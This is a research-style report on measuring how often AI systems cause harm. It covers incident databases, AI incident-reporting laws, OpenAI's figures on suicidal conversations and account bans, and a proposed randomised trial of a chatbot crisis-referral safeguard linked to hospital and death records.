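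### The argument about missing denominators

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that regulators count harms without measuring the opportunities for harm. Santoro, a management professor, advises the project behind both papers. His example is hiring, where an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. An employer that screens a million applicants with AI and one that screens ten would each count as one user.

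In medicine, it isn't even clear which denominator to use for a rate of harm. Santoro suggests three possibilities: every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient encounter in which AI was active. Suppose a hospital records 10 harms from 1 million outputs, 20,000 decisions and 5,000 encounters. The rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 2,000 decisions or 1 in 500 encounters. If the hospital then turns off half of the outputs because nobody reads them, the rate per output doubles even though no more patients are harmed. Counting decisions would be more useful for evaluating a safeguard that changes what clinicians do, but most hospital records don't flag the decisions that AI influenced.

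Waymo's competitors haven't published the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates, so Santoro is too optimistic in saying that driverless cars largely avoid the problem of missing denominators. Even with a denominator, a change in reporting can hide a safeguard's benefit, as in the invented chatbot example. Santoro also accepts that a rate of harm can't show whether AI caused the harm. Showing that requires a comparison with similar cases where AI wasn't used.

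### What the databases have achieved

Public AI incident databases are much better at showing that a problem can occur than at showing how often it does. A traffic camera once read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and criminals have used face-swapping software to get past a bank's identity checks. A developer can test for either problem after reading a single report.

Incident databases can also show when a problem comes back. The AIID uses the term "variant" for a separate event that involves the same system as an earlier incident and has a similar cause and harm. If a variant occurs after a company says it has fixed a fault, the fix was incomplete. The fix may still have prevented most cases, but the database can't show whether it did.

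Editors also record how organisations respond. Facebook, for example, said it had removed 610 accounts, 89 pages and 156 groups involved in a manipulation campaign. According to the AI Incident Database, Facebook explained how it had contained the problem but not how it would prevent another campaign. Such records can help a researcher find out when a company introduced a safeguard, but they can't show its effect.

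In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) reviews what the AIID has achieved since he began work on it in 2018. He says the database helped lay the foundations for the OECD's reporting framework and has supported thousands of researchers, educators and engineers. He also says The Guardian used the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, treat that article as a warning because the "study" in its headline was an informal blog post.

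McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incidents, but few have. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a written account of harm could help someone sue them. Governments are used to sharing information about security flaws, but collecting evidence that could make powerful companies liable is politically harder. The laws that require AI incident reports cover only the most serious cases.

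McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, and that governments start with security incidents. Both suggestions are practical, but neither would give outsiders much evidence about a safeguard such as one against chatbots encouraging self-harm. He also tells companies that incident reporting is the most effective way to show that their technology is getting safer. That would be true only if they also published exposure data, and his editorial guide warns against treating incident counts as safety rates.

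### What a database would need to evaluate a safeguard

The AIID's rules exclude many of a safeguard's successes. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, editors can record a near harm. They usually don't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. This rule makes sense for a list of failures, but an analyst who used the list to estimate how often safeguards fail would get a figure that was far too high.

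The AI Incident Database's main fields cover the date, the developer, the organisation using the system, the people harmed and the system itself. A researcher would need more information than this to evaluate a safeguard.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Software version when the harm occurred | A product can change greatly while keeping its name |
| Whether the safeguard was present, switched on and triggered | Separates harm the safeguard failed to stop from harm it never had a chance to stop |
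| Number of people harmed, and how badly | One entry can describe one injury or thousands |
| How the incident came to light | Shows whether a lawsuit or a new editor has changed reporting |
| Exposure with and without the safeguard | Turns the counts into rates |
| Share of harms reported in each group | Shows whether the safeguard changed harm or only its visibility |

Database editors could fill in the first four rows of the table for some incidents if companies disclosed enough. The last two rows describe all use of a product, so incident reports alone cannot fill them in. That would require companies to publish usage figures and someone to look for unreported harm, for example by surveying users.

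Without usage figures, a researcher could try quasi-induced exposure, which estimates use from incidents the safeguard shouldn't affect. PARTS did this with cars struck from behind. For a filter that blocks encouragement of self-harm, a researcher might use incidents in which the same chatbots invented legal citations. If the filter worked, self-harm incidents should be a smaller share of the two kinds combined for chatbots that have it. But invented citations depend on how many lawyers use a chatbot, so they may track its overall use less well than rear-end strikes track how far a car travels. Any tendency of the press to report one kind of incident more than the other would also have to be the same for chatbots with and without the filter, and a single lawsuit over a teenager's death could change that.

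## Reports required by law and figures published by AI developers

AI developers know how many people use their products, which version each person had and when a safeguard was introduced. Public incident databases lack most of this information. Some developers must now report serious incidents to governments, and some publish their own safety figures, so these reports and figures are obvious places to look for a rate of harm.

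Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count only four places that had made incident reporting compulsory by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. General-purpose AI means systems, such as chatbots, that people can use for many tasks. China's rules require companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. New York has since passed a reporting law, the RAISE Act.

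### What the laws require

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What is published | Exposure required? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident that a high-risk system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Nothing required | No | Formally, but the rules that define "high-risk" don't apply yet |
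| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Nothing required | No | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual totals, from 2027 | No | Yes |
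| New York, RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report | No | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a company to report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Some incidents have shorter deadlines, and a company can send an incomplete report first, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

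Article 73's duty to report incidents is limited to high-risk systems, so it has little or nothing to cover until the rules that define those systems apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The regulation didn't postpone Article 73 itself, which is in a different chapter of the Act. Before the final vote, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the duties facing delay.

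Even after those dates, high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) This exemption could make a good safeguard look harmful. Suppose an exempt system causes 20 serious incidents a year, and the company adds a safeguard that halves them. If regulators treat the safeguard as a significant design change, the company must start reporting incidents, and the official count rises from 0 to 10.

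The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission published a reporting template that November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026).

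### Why the reports don't give a rate of harm

Researchers couldn't use reports made under any of these four laws to calculate harm rates with and without a safeguard, because none of the laws requires companies to report exposure. The federal order on driverless cars doesn't require it either. The EU and New York reports would at least concern identifiable products, but outsiders have no right to see them.

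California's law is the least suitable because it covers mainly extreme events. Its critical safety incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident) and death or injury from loss of control of a model. A chatbot user's suicide would not normally qualify. Suppose developers reported four incidents in the year before a safeguard and two in the year after, with the same amount of use. The rate ratio would be 0.5, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 3.5, so the safeguard could have prevented nearly all such incidents or more than tripled them.

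Under Article 73, a company reports an incident only if it thinks its system probably caused it. Reports will therefore miss harm that shows up only across a large group, as reports about medical devices do. If a chatbot slightly raises the risk of self-harm among a million vulnerable users, the number of cases will rise, but each case may look like one that would have happened anyway, so the company may have no reason to report it.

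Regulators could get more information than the reports contain. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order the provider to explain its system and keep relevant data, and could presumably ask for usage figures, as NHTSA can ask for mileage during an investigation. But it can use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so academics couldn't expect to receive it.

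The monitoring plan that companies must write for each high-risk system may be a better opportunity. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included monthly use, the software version and the safeguards switched on, regulators would have the denominators they now lack. But the template is voluntary according to the regulation's preamble, so companies could leave those parts out.

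One EU rule requires evidence that a safeguard works. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, the safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of generating such material. A company could show this by testing how often its system produces the material. Such a test comes closer to measuring harm than most tests do, because creating the image is itself abusive. It still wouldn't show whether fewer people became victims, since offenders could switch to another company's system.

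### Proposals for better reporting

Wei and Heim, of the research organisation RAND, examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. They argue that a system designed to help companies learn from mistakes usually conflicts with one designed to hold them accountable, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer information. They suggest considering separate systems, one for compulsory reports of severe harm and another for voluntary reports of lesser problems.

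Voluntary reporting systems need the industry's cooperation. NASA's aviation system has it, but when American regulators copied the model for railways, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. A researcher who wants a complete count would therefore need compulsory reports.

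Wei and Heim also recommend collecting near misses, which are much more common than harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Larger numbers would make trends easier to detect, but near misses are a surrogate for harm, and a safeguard can change the relationship between the two. For example, if an AI system causes 10 injuries and 3,000 near misses a year, a safeguard that steps in at the last moment might turn five of the injuries into near misses. That would halve injuries but raise near misses to 3,005.

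Compulsory reporting may reduce harm as well as record it. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that consumers complained of identity theft 10.1% less often when states required companies to report security breaches to the attorney general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, even when the thief also took the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Kesari could measure these effects because consumers' complaints didn't depend on companies' reports. An evaluation of an AI reporting law would also need a record of harm that doesn't depend on the reports the law requires.

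*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and organisations, and reports from the public. This would catch more harm than any one channel. Researchers could also compare the company and public lists to estimate how much harm all the channels miss, because these lists should depend less on each other than two databases that rely on the same newspapers.

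Their other proposals would improve the information about each case. A standard classification would let analysts combine reports from different industries, and an independent board would investigate the causes of major incidents, as such boards do in transport. Automated data collection could record details such as which safeguards had triggered, without relying on anyone's memory.

Neither framework would be enough to evaluate a safeguard unless it also covered use without incidents. Wei and Heim mention evaluating safety measures as one purpose of incident data, but the seven features they use to describe a reporting system don't include exposure, meaning how much a system is used. An annual report on usage would fill this gap at little cost. California has required companies testing driverless cars to report the miles they drive each year.

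### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

Developers also publish figures that no law requires. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this is about 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million users.

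OpenAI updated its default model and added other safeguards, such as easier access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks. It estimates that replies that didn't fully comply with its guidelines for conversations about self-harm and suicide were 65% less common afterward. This is a surrogate measure, and OpenAI gives no figures on whether fewer users hurt themselves.

How much harm the improvement prevents depends on how much harm the bad replies were causing:

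reduction in harm = share of harm caused by undesired replies × fall in undesired replies

A 65% fall in undesired replies would prevent 6.5% of self-harm among these users if such replies caused 10% of it, but only 0.65% if they caused 1%. Nobody has measured that share. The formula could also underestimate the benefit, because a good reply might prevent self-harm that undesired replies did not cause, for example by persuading someone to call a helpline.

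The formula also assumes that all undesired replies are equally dangerous, but a reply can fail to comply fully without being dangerous. Suppose that, of 100 undesired replies, 10 encourage self-harm and 90 merely omit a helpline number. If the update eliminates 65 of the omissions and none of the replies that encourage self-harm, undesired replies fall by 65%. OpenAI doesn't break down its figure by severity, so readers can't tell whether the worst replies fell by more or less than the rest.

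It also omits how common undesired replies were in ordinary use before the update. A fall from 20% of conversations to 7% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.07% are both reductions of 65%. If 1.2 million people each had one such conversation a week, the first would mean 156,000 fewer conversations with undesired replies each week, and the second would mean 1,560 fewer.

OpenAI also reported improvements in two other tests. In one, clinicians rated 630 replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. In the other, an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the new model scored 91% compliant, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. The failure rate therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction. Both tests use deliberately hard cases, so these failure rates don't apply to typical conversations.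 OpenAI also recruited the clinicians from a network whose members helped write ideal replies for the model, so their ratings are less independent than an outside group's would be.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but we can't easily judge how good that is without knowing how many replies they approved. If they approved half, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28. The disagreement shows that even experts don't share one definition of a safe reply, though it doesn't necessarily favour the new model.

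The 0.15% figure could be more useful than the 65%, because it estimates how many users are at risk, which is part of the exposure needed to calculate a harm rate. However, OpenAI warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. If 0.10% of users really showed signs of suicidal planning, and the system caught 80% of them but also flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of all users, and nearly half of those flags would be false alarms.

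The share of flagged users can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. OpenAI expects to refine its definitions and says future figures may not be comparable with these. If users learn that the word "suicide" brings up a hotline number and start avoiding the word, the flagged share will fall even though the same number of people are in danger.

### Blocked requests and banned accounts

Counts of blocked requests and banned accounts seem closer to harm, because they come from real attempts at fraud or abuse. But the number of bans combines three things:

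bans = abusive accounts × share detected + legitimate accounts banned by mistake

The table shows how bans could double from one half-year to the next for three different reasons. The numbers are invented.

| | Abusive accounts | Share detected | Banned by mistake | Total bans | Abusive accounts still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 2,000 | 40% | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Second half-year, better detection | 2,000 | 90% | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
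| Second half-year, more abuse | 4,500 | 40% | 200 | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| Second half-year, more false alarms | 2,000 | 40% | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

A company could announce 2,000 bans in all three cases, even though the number of abusive accounts it missed would have fallen by five-sixths in one, more than doubled in another and stayed the same in the third. A fall in bans is just as ambiguous, because criminals may have given up or found a way to avoid detection.

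Counts of blocked requests are even harder to interpret. One person rewording a forbidden request can be blocked ten times and succeed on the eleventh attempt, so the safeguard fails even though the count shows ten successes. A person whose account is banned may open another or move to a competitor, as criminals can move from a well-protected firm to a less protected one.

Companies could resolve some of this by checking a random sample of accounts that they haven't banned. If reviewers examined 10,000 of them and found three abusive ones, a service with 10 million accounts would have about 3,000 abusive accounts still active, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 600 to 8,800. Repeating the check every six months would help distinguish better detection from more abuse, although detecting anything but a big change would require a larger sample. Reviewing a random sample of bans would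 show how many were mistakes. Appeals are a weaker guide because some wrongly banned users won't appeal.

Even an accurate count of abusive accounts doesn't show how many people were harmed, because one fraudulent account might have hundreds of victims and another none. To find that number, a researcher would have to combine the developer's records with losses reported by banks or victims.

### Reasons for not sharing, and replies to them

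Fear of liability is probably the most important reason for developers to be cautious about this kind of research. Wei and Heim found that people and companies in other industries often give it, along with uncertainty about the law, as a reason for not reporting incidents. Some firms intentionally keep less documentation because they fear liability, which makes a reporting requirement less useful.

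One way to encourage incident reporting is to protect the reports from legal discovery, the process by which the other side in a lawsuit obtains documents. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said this protection would make them more likely to report incidents. But someone injured by an AI system may need the reports as evidence. A compromise would be to protect the report while leaving the original conversation logs available to courts. Liability is a weaker reason for withholding usage figures, since a company doesn't admit fault by publishing how many people used its product each month.

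Privacy is a stronger objection when a study needs individual records. Conversations about suicide are sensitive, and linking them to hospital files would require someone to know who each user is. If users feared being identified, some might stop confiding in a chatbot, which would change the behaviour the study was meant to measure.

A trusted intermediary could link the data and publish only totals, as MITRE does for American carmakers. Health data needs more protection than a car's list of features. The EU's 2026 amendments widen companies' permission to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if no other party gets access to the data, so a study of self-harm would have to rely on separate rules for scientific research.

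Competition also discourages sharing, because a company that publishes its failures may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. Companies with good results have an incentive to publish, so voluntary figures may be a biased sample of the industry. Requiring the same figures from every developer would remove both the disadvantage and the bias.

Developers can't tell from their logs what happens after a conversation ends. A user who stops replying may have gone to sleep, called a friend or attempted suicide. But researchers don't rely on carmakers' data to find crashes. Similarly, an AI developer could record which users had a safeguard and when, and researchers could get the outcomes from hospital records and death registers.

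## Designing an outcome study for a chatbot safeguard

Many chatbots suggest a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. A search for chatbot studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that used hospital or death records to test whether this reduces self-harm.

Recent studies don't measure whether a chatbot safeguard reduces harm. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested Sona, a wellbeing chatbot that alerts a clinician when a user seems suicidal. In the study's second phase, clinicians began trying to contact users an average of about 12 minutes after an alert and reached 73 of 172 people. Everyone had the same safeguard and the study didn't count self-harm, so it can't show whether the calls prevented any. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* had a control group, but the study lasted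 only three weeks and measured symptoms such as depression.

### Trials of digital crisis support

The best model for a chatbot study is the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (SPOT), which randomised 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. Each week, software found eligible patients in health records and randomly assigned them to usual care or to an offer of one of two extra programmes, delivered mainly by online message. In one programme, a care manager checked patients' risk and encouraged them to get follow-up treatment. The other used online videos and a coach to teach four skills for coping with painful emotions. The researchers identified self-harm from health records, insurance claims and death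 certificates, so the results didn't depend on patients answering a survey.

Neither programme reduced self-harm. According to *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), 162 patients in usual care harmed themselves within 18 months, compared with 172 offered care management and 206 offered skills training, in groups of almost equal size. The rate of self-harm was 29% higher with skills training than with usual care (97.5% confidence interval, 2% to 64%). The skills training was based on a proven therapy, so a well-intentioned crisis feature with a plausible method could still cause harm.

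SPOT also shows why researchers should compare everyone offered a safeguard with everyone not offered it. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that patients who actively declined a programme had the lowest risk of self-harm, and those who started but stopped within three months had the highest. Participants and refusers were different kinds of people, so comparing them would not have isolated the programme's effect.

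A trial on Koko, a mental health app, more closely resembled a chatbot referral. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a short automated exercise meant to get people in crisis to use the services suggested to them. According to the trial's registry record, *Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention*, users were randomised when they opened the app but entered the study only if software judged from their posts that they were in crisis. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, a review, reports that the exercise increased the use of crisis services by 23%. That is encouraging, but users reported their own use of these services, and contacting a crisis service is a surrogate for avoiding self-harm.

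### A proposed study

The design in this table is a proposal. It combines SPOT's outcome records with Koko's method of enrolling users.

| Choice | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | A fixed version of a feature that asks users who decline help what is stopping them, responds to the answer and offers a one-tap connection to a human crisis counsellor |
| Comparison | The chatbot's existing referral to a crisis line |
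| Eligible users | Adults who have agreed to record linkage and whom the chatbot's detector flags as suicidal |
| Main outcome | First hospital-treated self-harm, including emergency visits, or death by suicide |
| Other outcomes | Deaths alone, hospital admissions for self-harm, and self-harm reported in a survey |
| Exposure and follow-up | 12 months from the first flag, however much the person uses the chatbot |
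| Assignment | At random, by person, before any flag |
| Analysis | By assigned version, with the plan published before enrolment begins |

The proposed safeguard would ask users who decline a referral what is stopping them from seeking help. Chatbots already make referrals. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, and every conversation included a recommendation to seek outside help, nearly always in the chatbot's first reply. When the scripted user refused, some chatbots dropped the recommendation at once, while others were still repeating it after ten refusals. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help after a refusal asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The Koko result suggests the safeguard could persuade more people to get help.

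Researchers could instead study Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature launched in May 2026 that can alert someone the user has chosen. But users have to set it up in advance, and NPR (2026) found that ChatGPT didn't mention it to a new user during sign-up. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" without giving a number. If 5% of invited users set it up and it reduced their self-harm by a quarter, self-harm among all invited users would fall by only 1.25%, which makes the feature much harder to evaluate than one that is on by default.

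Both groups need the same detector. If the new version also flagged people in milder distress, its flagged users would have a lower rate of self-harm even if the feature did nothing. Sepsis alerts can similarly change which patients get a diagnosis. Because both groups share a detector, the study can't measure the value of detection itself. To measure that, researchers would have to compare all users, most of whom are never flagged. If flagged users accounted for 5% of self-harm, preventing a tenth of theirs would reduce the total by 0.5%, and even a trial with every person in the United States would be too small to detect that.

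The study excludes adolescents because they need separate consent arrangements, although there is a strong case for studying them next. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

Exposure is simpler to measure than it was for cars, because each person counts for the same 12 months. The researchers shouldn't divide self-harm by hours of chatbot use, because the safeguard may change those hours. If the safeguard halved people's use and had no effect on self-harm, the rate of self-harm per hour would double.

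### How many users the study needs

This formula gives the number of users needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the risk without the new feature and d is the absolute difference in risk that the study should be able to detect. Suppose that 0.5% of users would harm themselves within a year and the feature prevents a tenth of those cases, so that d is 0.05 percentage points:

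n = 16 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.0005² ≈ 318,000

If r is the relative reduction, then d = rp, so for rare harms the expected number of harms in the comparison group, np, is about 16/r², whatever the baseline risk. A study needs about 1,600 harms in that group to detect a 10% reduction and about 256 to detect a 25% reduction. The baseline risk determines how many people researchers have to follow to see that many harms.

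The table repeats the calculation with more realistic risks.

| People and outcome | Baseline risk | Users per group, 10% reduction | Users per group, 25% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed risk of self-harm | 0.5% a year | 318,000 | 51,000 |
| US population, emergency visits for suicide attempts | 0.19% a year | 841,000 | 134,000 |
| SPOT patients in usual care, all self-harm | 3.1% in 18 months | 50,000 | 8,000 |
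| Flagged users, half like SPOT patients and half like the US population | 1.13% a year | 140,000 | 22,400 |
| All SPOT patients, deaths from self-harm | 0.24% in 18 months | 661,000 | 106,000 |
| General population, suicide | 0.014% a year | 11.4 million | 1.8 million |

The risk in the second row is the 600,000 annual emergency visits that Simon and colleagues cite, divided by a population of about 320 million. This figure is slightly too high because some people make more than one visit. For SPOT's usual-care group, the published abstract gives a risk of 3.27%, the same as for care management, but the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory gives 3.1%. The lower figure fits the number of events better.

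The fourth row is the best guess for the proposed study. It is based on the assumption that half of flagged users have the yearly risk of SPOT patients and half are false alarms with an ordinary risk. Nobody has published the real figure. A pilot that linked a few thousand flagged users to hospital records would give a better estimate. It would be worth doing first, because the actual risk in SPOT was lower than the 3.8% Simon and colleagues had planned for.

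The size of the effect matters even more, because halving it quadruples the number of users needed. If the feature persuades 40% of flagged users to accept help, and this prevents a quarter of their self-harm, the overall reduction is 10%. If only 20% accept help, the reduction is 5% and the study needs about 560,000 users per group. Health-system leaders told SPOT's planners that they were unlikely to adopt an outreach programme unless it cut risk by about 25%. A 10% reduction could still be worthwhile for a chatbot, because software costs less per user than care managers, although human counsellors would have to answer the extra calls.

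### The ethics of each comparison

The most direct trial, and the one needing the fewest people, would give some users a referral and others nothing. The argument for it is that nobody knows whether referrals prevent self-harm, but the company would be withholding a crisis number from people who had just said they wanted to die. A developer that removed its existing referrals couldn't tell an ethics board, as SPOT's researchers could, that the comparison group would get exactly what it would have got without the trial. The developer could also break California law, which since January 2026 has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

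The proposed study compares two versions that both refer users to help, so nobody loses protection they already have. This weakens the ethical objection but doesn't remove it, because the new version might do harm, as SPOT's skills training did, and users in the other group go without it if it works. The main drawback is that the study would show only whether the new feature improves on the existing referral, not whether the existing referral does any good.

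One of the two versions should be the current one. If a company compared only new versions, it could mistake the better of them for an improvement on the current one. In SPOT, the rate of self-harm was 1.07 times that of usual care in the care management group and 1.29 times in the skills training group. Without the usual-care group, care management would have appeared to reduce self-harm by about 17% (1 − 1.07/1.29), although it did no better than usual care.

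A company could also introduce the feature region by region in a random order. Everyone would eventually get it, which is easier to defend in public, and crisis services would have time to hire staff for each new region. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk* reports that the second ED-SAFE study, which tried to improve suicide prevention in eight American emergency departments, introduced its changes in stages. People in later regions would still have to wait, and if the delay is only for research, they bear the same risk as a control group without having agreed to it.

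Assigning whole regions also requires more users, because people in one region share hospitals, crisis services and local events. In a simple comparison of regions, the sample has to be multiplied by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of flagged users per region and ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a region. With 10,000 users per region and a ρ of only 0.0005, the multiplier is 6, so the study needs 840,000 users per group instead of 140,000. Comparing each region with its own past outcomes would offset some of that increase. Regional rollout is the better choice if the feature depends on local staff or if users in one group would influence those in the other. Otherwise, randomising individuals between two versions is more informative and at least as fair.

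### Linking accounts to hospital and death records

Researchers have linked online accounts to death records before. Hobbs and Fowler (2014), in *Prediction of Mortality Using On-Line, Self-Reported Health Data*, did this for 188,698 Californians who had taken an online health survey. They turned each person's name and date of birth into a one-way hash, a code that can't easily be reversed. The same details always produce the same code, so they could match codes across the two sets of records and then work with numbered records. They found 1,046 deaths, only 32 of them suicides.

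A much larger study, *Online social integration is associated with reduced mortality risk* (Hobbs, Burke and colleagues, 2016), compared 12.7 million Californian Facebook profiles with the state's death records. Among registered voters, Facebook users were about 12% less likely to die in a given year than non-users, though the researchers didn't claim that Facebook caused the difference. The university's ethics board waived consent for analysing existing data, and two state committees also approved the study. Facebook reviewed it internally, and one of the researchers worked there.

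The Facebook study also shows how unreliable account details can be. The researchers had to exclude people who shared a name and birthday with anyone else in California or had a birthday of 1 January, the site's default. Only 4.0 million of the remaining profiles matched a voter record. In the full set of profiles, the death rate was 63% of the rate among voters. Hobbs and colleagues thought failed matches might partly explain this. If users in the full set were as healthy as the Facebook users in the voter file, matching missed more than a quarter of their deaths.

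In a randomised study, missed matches should be equally common in both groups, so their only effect would be to increase the number of users needed. If linkage missed a quarter of self-harm cases, the proposed study would need about 187,000 users per group instead of 140,000. Matching a user to the wrong person is worse, because it adds harms unrelated to the safeguard and makes the two groups look more alike.

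Consent is harder to arrange for a chatbot trial than it was for the Facebook study or SPOT. The Facebook study didn't change anyone's experience of the site, whereas a trial would change how the chatbot treats some users. SPOT changed what patients were offered, but its ethics boards allowed randomisation without consent. They accepted that the relevant risk was the minimal risk the study added, not the patients' existing risk of suicide. Patients received information about the programme with the offer and could decline. SPOT's health systems had also told their members that researchers might use their records, but chatbot users wouldn't expect a company to link their conversations to their hospital records.

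The proposed study should ask for permission to link records when people open an account or at another calm moment, and let them withdraw it later. *The Role of Practitioner- and User-Set Goals in Engagement and Psychological Distress* reports that Kooth, a British online support service for young people, asks for research consent at registration and lets users change their minds at any time. Kooth's records would be hard to link because the service is anonymous and has little ability to verify who its users are, according to *Digital mental health service engagement changes during Covid-19*. The chatbot company needs to give the intermediary that links the records only an identity code, the assigned version and the date of the first flag, not the conversations.

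Asking people for permission to link their records would slow recruitment. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, according to the estimate based on OpenAI's figures. If 2% of them live in a country with complete hospital and death registers, and 10% of those agree to linkage, 2,400 people a week could be enrolled. Even if they were all different people every week, enrolling 280,000 would take more than two years. Enrolling the 44,800 needed to detect a 25% reduction would take about 19 weeks. People who agree may also differ from those who don't, so the effect among everyone else could be larger or smaller, though this wouldn't bias the comparison between the study's two groups.

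### Four threats to the result

The most serious threat is that a safeguard can reduce harm yet increase recorded emergencies by encouraging people to seek care. In an invented example, users with the existing referral harm themselves 1,000 times, and 50% of the cases reach a hospital. Users with the new version harm themselves 900 times, and 60% of the cases reach a hospital. Hospitals therefore record 500 cases with the existing referral and 540 with the new version, so the new version appears to increase self-harm by 8% although it reduced it by 10%.

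To guard against this, the main outcome excludes emergency visits for suicidal thoughts without an injury or poisoning, since the safeguard may be meant to encourage those visits. The researchers should also analyse deaths and hospital admissions separately, because people have less choice about whether severe injuries are treated. In SPOT, which did this, severe self-harm was 34% more common with skills training than with usual care (97.5% range, 6% less to 91% more). This suggests that extra visits for minor injuries don't explain the overall increase, although the range is wide. A survey of a random sample of users could pick up self-harm that didn't lead to a hospital visit, but people who have died can't answer it and those in crisis may not.

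Users can also move to another chatbot. If a fifth of the people assigned to the new version have their crisis conversations elsewhere, a 10% reduction shrinks to 8% and the study needs 1.6 times as many users. Repeated questions about getting help might drive people away. The company's data would then show fewer suicidal conversations, which could be mistaken for success. Using hospital and death records avoids this mistake because they cover people whichever chatbot they use.

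Someone with two accounts could end up in both groups, and a family might share a single account. The researchers should assign versions by verified identity, so that all of a person's accounts get the same version, and exclude accounts that several people appear to use. The study can't include conversations from people who aren't logged in.

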